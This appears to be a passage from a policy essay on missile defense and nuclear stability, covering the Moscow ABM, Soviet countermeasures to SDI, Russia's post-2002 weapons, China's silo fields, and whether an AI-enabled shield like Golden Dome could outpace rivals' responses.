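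Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies when the United States has two major nuclear rivals, because any two of the three powers could combine against the third and gain superiority in a first strike. Two attackers would have more warheads to aim at silos and airfields, but they would not necessarily be better at finding submarines, which remain the safest part of the American force.

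A defense can improve crisis stability when it protects retaliatory weapons instead of cities. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 400 missile silos, and the defender has 100 reliable short-range interceptors. The defender can secretly choose 50 silos and stop both warheads aimed at each, so 50 missiles survive. Because the attacker does not know which silos are defended, it would have to fire a third warhead at all 400 to destroy more of them, and the defender could still save 33. Short-range interceptors beside remote silos would do little to protect cities, so they would not threaten the other side's retaliation. This was one reason some arms control experts favored defending missile fields while opposing shields over cities.

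Even a leaky shield complicates an attack, because an attacker that must destroy six particular targets cannot be sure which warheads will arrive. It has to send more or accept that the attack may fail. Supporters in the Reagan years argued that military planners, who tend to assume the worst, would overestimate an opponent's defense and become more careful. That may well be true of a state thinking about starting a war, but a state worried about its ability to retaliate would make the same pessimistic assumptions and conclude that it needed more missiles or a faster launch.

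Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist and strategist, argued that a government should prepare to survive a nuclear war in case deterrence failed. According to Deaile, Kahn did not expect a perfect shield and accepted that rivals would try to defeat it. He still thought interceptors and civil defense could limit the damage and help a country recover.

Many supporters also object on moral grounds to deliberately leaving civilians exposed. Trachtenberg calls protecting them the "morally justifiable and prudent course of action." The objection is strong, especially for people who had no say in their government's nuclear policy, but a shield that made war more likely could lead to more deaths than it prevented. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of warheads that arrive, a shield that stops 100 of 600 prevents a sixth of the deaths. A 20 percent increase in the chance of such an attack would cancel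 that benefit. Against a single accidental launch, the shield could prevent every death, so the risk would have to rise much more before the shield did harm overall.

### If both sides had shields

Sharing the technology would not necessarily solve the problem, even though neither side would then be defenseless. Suppose that two rivals each have 600 warheads and a shield that can stop 100. If a first strike by either side would leave the other with only 60 warheads, the attacker's shield could stop them all. Both sides, rather than only one, could then hope to escape retaliation, and each would know that the other could too.

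To escape this trap, the two sides would have to protect far more of their weapons or cut their arsenals until the shields could stop everything. In *A New Paradigm* (2021), Raymond Smith, a former American diplomat, proposes cutting each nuclear power's arsenal to at most 100 offensive weapons and allowing, for example, up to 500 defensive ones. Countries would also freeze research on offensive weapons, improve defenses together and accept intrusive inspections.

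The large surplus of interceptors is meant to make cheating pointless. Suppose one country hid 50 extra warheads and attacked with 150. The defender could fire three interceptors at each, with Smith's target of 90 percent reliability. If the interceptors failed independently, each warhead would have a 0.1 percent chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one arrived would be about 14 percent. A 1 percent chance that all three interceptors misidentified the same warhead would let through another 1.5 on average. Smith's arrangement would greatly reduce the worst outcome but still depend on solving the decoy problem.

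Moving to fewer missiles and stronger defenses would be risky. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling pointed out that limits on missile numbers can look very different when considering a surprise attack. If one missile in ten would survive, a limit of 600 leaves 60, while a limit of 100 leaves ten. Countries would have to make their remaining weapons safer from attack before cutting deeply or adding many interceptors. Kent and Thaler thought that effective bombers would be critical to such a transition, presumably because a missile shield would not stop them. Smith accepts that political conditions do not yet allow the transition.

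Reagan's offer at Reykjavik to share SDI met the same lack of trust. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. There were also practical reasons for doubt, since a later president could have withdrawn the offer, and whichever side finished first would have had an advantage until the other caught up. Sharing a shield run by AI would be harder still, because its software would show a rival which decoys the defense could recognize, and handing over the underlying methods could end the AI lead that had made the shield possible.

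An American or Russian shield would also affect other nuclear states. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* considered American and Russian defenses after the Cold War, when the British, French and Chinese arsenals were becoming relatively more important. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, and in 2010 it announced a limit of 40 warheads on board. A Russian shield that could stop 100 warheads could in principle stop all of them. An agreement that reassured the United States and Russia could therefore give Britain a reason to build more weapons.

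In his 1984 article "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad," Glaser argued that even if both superpowers had highly effective defenses, they would not necessarily be safer than under mutual vulnerability. Such a world would be fragile, because a decoy or software attack that let ten more warheads through would matter far more if none could get through before than if 1,000 already could. Both sides would therefore compete intensely for small advantages and fear secret breakthroughs. Effective shields could also make large conventional wars between the superpowers more likely by removing the danger of nuclear escalation. Smith would reply that mutual vulnerability could also fail, with much worse consequences, and that cooperation could limit the competition. His answer is strongest if inspectors can detect a new offensive weapon before it is ready, which is difficult when the important change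 may be in software.

### What a one-sided shield could force a rival to do

A one-sided shield would be most useful for resisting threats. If North Korea had ten missiles that could reach the United States and Washington could reliably stop them, threats against American cities would have little effect. The United States could defend South Korea with less fear of losing Los Angeles. Deaile considers reassuring allies in this way potentially the largest strategic benefit of Golden Dome. Kahn made a similar point about the Cold War, arguing that allies would be more likely to believe an American promise to fight for them if Americans had some protection from the consequences.

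A shield over the United States would have limited benefits even against North Korea, which could still threaten Seoul and Tokyo with shorter-range missiles that the shield could not stop. Allies might welcome a stronger US promise to defend them but worry that Washington had become more willing to fight a war on their territory.

A shield that stopped 100 warheads would weaken Russian or Chinese threats to use a few weapons but would not remove the threat of a full attack. To gain more leverage, the shield's owner would have to convince its rival that it might launch a counterforce first strike. This threat would be dangerous because it could lead the rival to launch on warning or fire early.

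A country with a shield that could stop its rival's whole arsenal would have much more influence. It could intervene in regional wars without expecting nuclear missiles to hit its cities, and could threaten to escalate in ways its rival could not match. But it still could not back every demand with a believable nuclear threat, because a nuclear attack would kill enormous numbers of people, might spread fallout to friendly countries, and would turn much of the world against the attacker. The United States was the only nuclear power when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, yet it responded with an airlift, and the blockade lasted almost 11 months.

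The rival would also have to believe that giving in would make it safer. A government told to surrender its remaining nuclear weapons might expect further demands once they were gone. If it saw no safe way to comply, it could keep its forces on alert, hide weapons near the shield owner's allies, or give local commanders the authority to launch. The shield's owner would then have to decide whether demanding another concession was worth that risk.

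## How rival states have responded to missile defenses

Deterrence theory predicts that a state will respond to a rival's missile defenses by building weapons that can get past them. The record since the 1960s mostly fits this prediction, but it is often hard to show that a defense led a rival to build a particular weapon, because governments also build weapons to replace old missiles on schedule, to copy each other and to gain prestige. The best evidence comes from internal documents and from weapons that make little sense unless their owner fears interception.

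### The defense around Moscow

The Soviet Union began building a missile defense around Moscow in the early 1960s and had 64 launchers there by the early 1970s. American planners feared it would grow into a nationwide system. The United States was already developing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, which would give a defender more warheads to stop. It deployed the missiles on land in 1970 and on submarines in 1971.

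The Moscow system was only one reason for these missiles. The Air Force also wanted to hit more targets without buying more missiles, and the United States kept the extra warheads even after the 1972 treaty ruled out a nationwide Soviet defense.

Britain had only four missile submarines and wanted to be able to destroy Moscow with whichever were at sea. In 1973 the government chose an upgrade called Chevaline, which replaced the three warheads on each Polaris missile with two hardened ones and a carrier full of decoys. Ministers kept the project secret from Parliament until 1980, by which time its cost had reached about £1 billion. It entered service in 1982. Britain is unlikely to have paid so much for a missile with fewer warheads unless it was worried about Moscow's interceptors.

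The Soviet Union took longer to improve its defense. According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, it approved a replacement, A-135, in 1978, first flew the interceptors at a test site in 1987, and finished installing them around Moscow in 1992. Chevaline had been at sea for ten years by then.

### The Soviet answer to Reagan

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on the defense industry. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to weaken their ability to retaliate. American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet defenses, judging that Moscow would have little confidence in its interceptors against a full attack but would value them against a weakened American second strike.

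The Soviet physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev and the defense scholar Andrei Kokoshin led a public study of SDI, which circulated in draft in Moscow in 1983 and was followed by a book in 1986. Their work became associated with an "asymmetric response," which meant defeating the American missile defense with cheaper countermeasures instead of building a Soviet copy. Velikhov also chaired a government commission, which concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

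Soviet weapons makers wanted to build their own version of the US Strategic Defense Initiative. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages, one for ground-based defenses and one for weapons in space. The research was meant to provide the technical basis for a layered shield by 1995, in case the country decided it needed one. The most visible result was Skif-DM, a mock-up of a laser battle station. After the Reykjavik summit, officials canceled its weapon experiments because they would have undercut Gorbachev's campaign against weapons in space. The launch went ahead in May 1987, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit.

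On 14 October 1986, two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. Nine months later, the military and industry presented their plans for an asymmetric response, which included one package of measures to attack the shield's satellites and another to help missiles survive. The protective measures were a shorter boost phase, heat-absorbing coatings, decoys, warheads that glide through the atmosphere, and missile bodies that spin so that a laser cannot keep heating one spot.

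Soviet designers also studied a "modular" version of the SS-18 with eight separate second stages. Once these separated, a boost-phase defense would have faced eight targets per missile and needed about eight times as many interceptors within reach. Soviet estimates suggested that the change would reduce the missile's payload only slightly.

The Soviet Union carried out almost none of the missile plans. It meant to use them only if arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and its next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s. Three anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests by 1990:

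- A gliding warhead, begun in 1987 as part of a missile project called Albatros, flew twice in 1990.
- IS-MU, a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon, entered service in April 1991. Russia retired it in August 1993.
- Naryad-V would have launched anti-satellite interceptors on SS-19 missiles from ordinary silos. Planners at one point discussed deploying as many as 100. It made one test flight, in November 1990.

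The documents leave little doubt that Soviet planners had SDI in mind, but many of the projects were older than SDI. The Skif laser dated from 1976, and Soviet weapons makers used SDI to get more money for it. Moscow approved a separate air-launched anti-satellite weapon in response to a similar American one, which the US Air Force had just tested for the second time.

Podvig (2013) concludes that SDI encouraged the Soviet Union to invest in missiles, although some of the program's defenders had argued that it would persuade Moscow to stop. In the mid-1980s, Moscow began several projects to build ICBMs that could counter such a system. But having these plans also made Soviet leaders confident enough to negotiate reductions in offensive weapons while SDI continued, so a rival that trusts its countermeasures may feel less need to build them.

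### The claim that Reagan bankrupted the Soviet Union

According to a popular account, the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to match SDI, or gave up the Cold War when it saw that it could not. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always held the milder view that the program played some role in the Soviet collapse.

Kataev's papers contradict the strong version. The most expensive projects in the Soviet response, such as the Moscow missile defense and the Energiya heavy rocket, were under way long before 1983. Most of the others never got beyond plans. Officials did not seriously discuss moving military money to civilian uses until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. Podvig finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading missiles for limits on the American program, and says Moscow was ready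 to postpone reductions until Washington changed its mind.

These papers are better evidence than most histories of SDI have had, since Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that the literature relied almost exclusively on American sources. However, they deal mainly with weapons programs, so they cannot rule out that SDI added to Soviet leaders' general feeling that their country was falling behind, though that would be a much smaller effect than bankrupting it. The episode offers little support for expecting a modern rival to exhaust itself or surrender when it sees a missile defense being built.

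### Russia's weapons after the treaty

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that it could defend itself against states such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2004, the year the first American interceptors were placed in silos in Alaska, Russia tested the Soviet gliding warhead again and presented it as a response to American plans.

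On 1 March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced six new weapons. Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, reports that Putin linked them to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and said they would restore Russia's deterrent. Two of them, Kinzhal and Zircon, have much shorter ranges than the other four, and Russia has used them with conventional warheads in Ukraine. Ukraine says it has shot down Kinzhal missiles, which Russia had said were impossible to intercept.

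The table covers the four with intercontinental range. It draws on Cole, Kristensen and colleagues, and Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*.

| Weapon | How it would get past a shield | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | about ten warheads plus decoys, a shorter boost phase, and routes over the South Pole | two successful flights and at least three failures; perhaps loaded in one silo |
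| Avangard, a glider | flies lower than an ordinary warhead and can turn | deployed on old SS-19 missiles; the second regiment may be incomplete |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | travels underwater | tested in October 2025; not thought operational in March 2026 |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | flies low and can go around defenses | first successful long flight in October 2025; launch site unfinished in March 2026 |

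Russia's Sarmat ICBM was supposed to enter service in 2018. A failed test in September 2024 badly damaged its silo, and it did not complete a second successful flight until May 2026. The commander of Russia's missile forces then told Putin that the first regiment would be in place by the end of the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026). *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes a June image that shows a missile-loading vehicle beside a Siberian silo, with the vehicle's platform raised and empty, but does not show the missile itself.

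Sending Sarmat over the South Pole would avoid north-facing American radars, although Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the missile's range matters more for publicity. This route would not help against space-based interceptors, which would attack the missile over Russia. Avangard is also vulnerable to these interceptors because an ordinary rocket launches it.

**Poseidon and Burevestnik** do not travel through space. In November 2025 Putin said both were ready for deployment, but there is little independent evidence of this. Burevestnik has had at least 13 tests since 2016, most of them failures, and an accident in 2019 killed at least five people. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported in August that both of Russia's flight-tracking aircraft had arrived at the Arctic test area. Two submarines can reportedly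 carry up to six Poseidons each, and the second was launched only in November 2025.

These two weapons are the best evidence that American defenses shaped Russia's choices. A torpedo would take days to cross an ocean, while an ICBM takes about half an hour. Russia has little reason to accept that delay and the danger of reactor-powered weapons unless it doubts that its missiles will always get through, though prestige may also have played a part. Work on the torpedo began before Putin's speech, since Arms Control Wonk's *Putin's wonder weapons* includes an article on it from November 2015.

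Russia's Sarmat missile is weaker evidence of a response to missile defenses, because it replaces about 40 SS-18s that date from 1988 and are wearing out. *Launches updates*, from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, concludes that Sarmat mainly preserves Russia's heavy missile force and that its shorter boost phase is the feature aimed at future defenses such as Golden Dome.

Russia may also be preparing to attack satellites. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) summarizes German media reports from 23 November that NATO intelligence expects Russia to put a nuclear weapon in orbit before the end of the year. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded, and German officials would not confirm them. Such a weapon would violate a 1967 treaty, and detonating it would probably destroy Russian and Chinese satellites too. It could also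 disable interceptors in low orbit, but Russia has many other reasons to threaten American satellites.

### China and North Korea

Satellite images from 2021 showed that China was building about 320 missile silos in three fields in its northern deserts. Work had begun by 2020, so Golden Dome cannot have been the cause, though earlier American defenses may have been. The Chinese government has not explained the silos in any detail.

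China's silos do more to protect its missiles from a first strike than to help them get past a shield. An attacker firing two warheads at each of the 320 silos would need 640, about two-fifths of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States. It would also have to attack the empty silos unless it knew which ones they were. But a shield makes this protection more valuable, because China would need more of its missiles to survive a first strike if interceptors might stop some of them. American advances in finding and destroying missiles, and China's wish to be treated as an equal great power, would explain the silos just as well as missile defense does.

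In July 2021 China sent a gliding weapon most of the way around the world on a low orbital path. According to press reports, it missed its target in China by about 40 km. The Chinese government said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Such weapons can pass beneath American midcourse interceptors, so missile defense is a likely motive, but there is no public evidence that China has deployed one.

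In January 2007 China tested a ground-launched anti-satellite missile by destroying one of its own weather satellites about 860 km up, well above the orbits where space-based interceptors would have to fly. China's main concern then was probably American reconnaissance and communications satellites, since the United States had no interceptors in space. The same kind of missile could also be used against a missile shield with interceptors in orbit.

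In 2026, North Korea included weapons for attacking enemy satellites among its military goals. This is a statement of intent, and apart from any effect on missile defenses, North Korea would benefit from blinding the satellites that track its launchers. Its newer solid-fueled missiles are harder to intercept in the boost phase, but it may value them mainly because crews can launch them with less preparation.

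### Reactions to Golden Dome and the end of New START

China and Russia issued a joint statement in May 2025 that called the American project deeply destabilizing. Later that month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said the project would turn space into a battlefield and start an arms race there. The Kremlin was milder at first. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the project a sovereign matter for the United States and said it made new talks on strategic stability necessary. Governments can make such statements without committing to anything, and Russia also says its new weapons can defeat any defense.

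Putin's offer on New START is more informative because it involved a concrete choice. In September 2025 he proposed that both countries keep the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, but warned that American steps such as putting interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. The treaty lapsed in February 2026. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal." Russia says it will keep to the limits for now and decide about 2027 later.

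The United States and Russia agreed to resume high-level military talks after the treaty expired, but Al Jazeera's *Putin hails Russia’s test launch of ‘most powerful missile in the world’* reported no progress toward a replacement by May. Russia had already stopped sharing data on its forces in 2023. Without that data, the United States will be less sure how many warheads a shield would have to stop, and analysts will find it harder to tell whether Russia is adding more in response.

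### The case that rivals would have built these weapons anyway

Trachtenberg rejects the idea that American defenses drive rivals to build more missiles. He says that this "action-reaction" account ignores history and that Russia and China are pursuing their own goal of displacing the United States as the leading world power.

Some evidence supports his view. Soviet strategic warheads increased several-fold in the dozen years after the 1972 treaty, when the United States had almost no missile defense. Russia has been reducing its ICBMs for three decades, including after the United States left the treaty. If defenses alone determined the size of arsenals, both trends should have been reversed.

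Rivals can respond to missile defenses by changing the kind of weapons they build as well as the number. Kristensen and colleagues attribute Russia's nuclear modernization partly to a desire for parity and prestige, partly to weak conventional forces, and partly to its leaders' long-held belief that American missile defense could one day threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Without American missile defense, Russia would still have replaced the SS-18 missile, but it would have had much less reason to revive a Soviet hypersonic glider or put a nuclear reactor in a cruise missile.

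The 44 American interceptors could never have stopped Russia's arsenal, so critics of the action-reaction account can argue that Russia used them as an excuse. Another explanation is that planners who need ten or more years to build a weapon have to prepare for the defense they may face by then. The Soviet documents support this explanation, because they describe countermeasures to a shield the United States had not yet designed.

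### Whether rivals can respond in time

The argument that a lead in AI could neutralize a rival's retaliation depends on building missile defenses faster than the rival can adapt. The table gives approximate dates for the decision or start of work and for the first significant deployment.

| Project | Began | Ready | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responses** | | | |
| Chevaline | 1973 | 1982 | 9 |
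| IS-MU anti-satellite weapon | 1984 or earlier | 1991 | at least 7 |
| Gliding warhead that led to Avangard | 1987 | 2021, first full regiment | 34, with long interruptions |
| Sarmat | about 2010 | 2026, if on schedule | 16 |
| China's silo fields | about 2020 | 2022, construction complete | 2 to 3 |
| **Shields** | | | |
| A-135 around Moscow | 1978 | 1992 | 14 |
| Interceptors in Alaska and California | 2002 | 2004 for the first, 2017 for all 44 | 2 to 15 |
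| Golden Dome, second stage | 2025 | 2035, planned | 10 |

Govind Pimpale expects that a state with a large AI lead could build its defenses in three to five years. Each of the new weapons in the table took longer than that. A rival that started designing a new missile only when construction began would probably not have it ready before the defenses were finished.

Rivals have usually started work on countermeasures before a defense was built. Soviet leaders approved a broad set of countermeasure plans in 1987, when SDI was still a research program. Russia and China have known since January 2025 that the United States intends to defend itself against them, and Pimpale does not expect AI to make the necessary hardware cheap until the mid-2030s. That gives them about ten years to add to the work they have already done. If both Avangard regiments have the usual six missiles each, Russia already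 has about a dozen gliders that American midcourse interceptors were not designed to stop.

Some responses are also much quicker than designing a new missile. Russia could load stored warheads onto its submarines within months, and China took only two or three years to build its silo fields. Stein and colleagues believe both countries could easily acquire highly effective countermeasures. But a first strike could destroy many of the added warheads before launch, so adding warheads quickly helps most when they are well hidden.

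AI might also help a rival design its response faster, but it would do less to speed up testing and production, which caused many of the delays to Russia's Sarmat missile. After a failed test wrecked a silo, Russia had to repair or replace it and build more missiles before it could try again. A state racing to test thousands of interceptors would run into similar failures.
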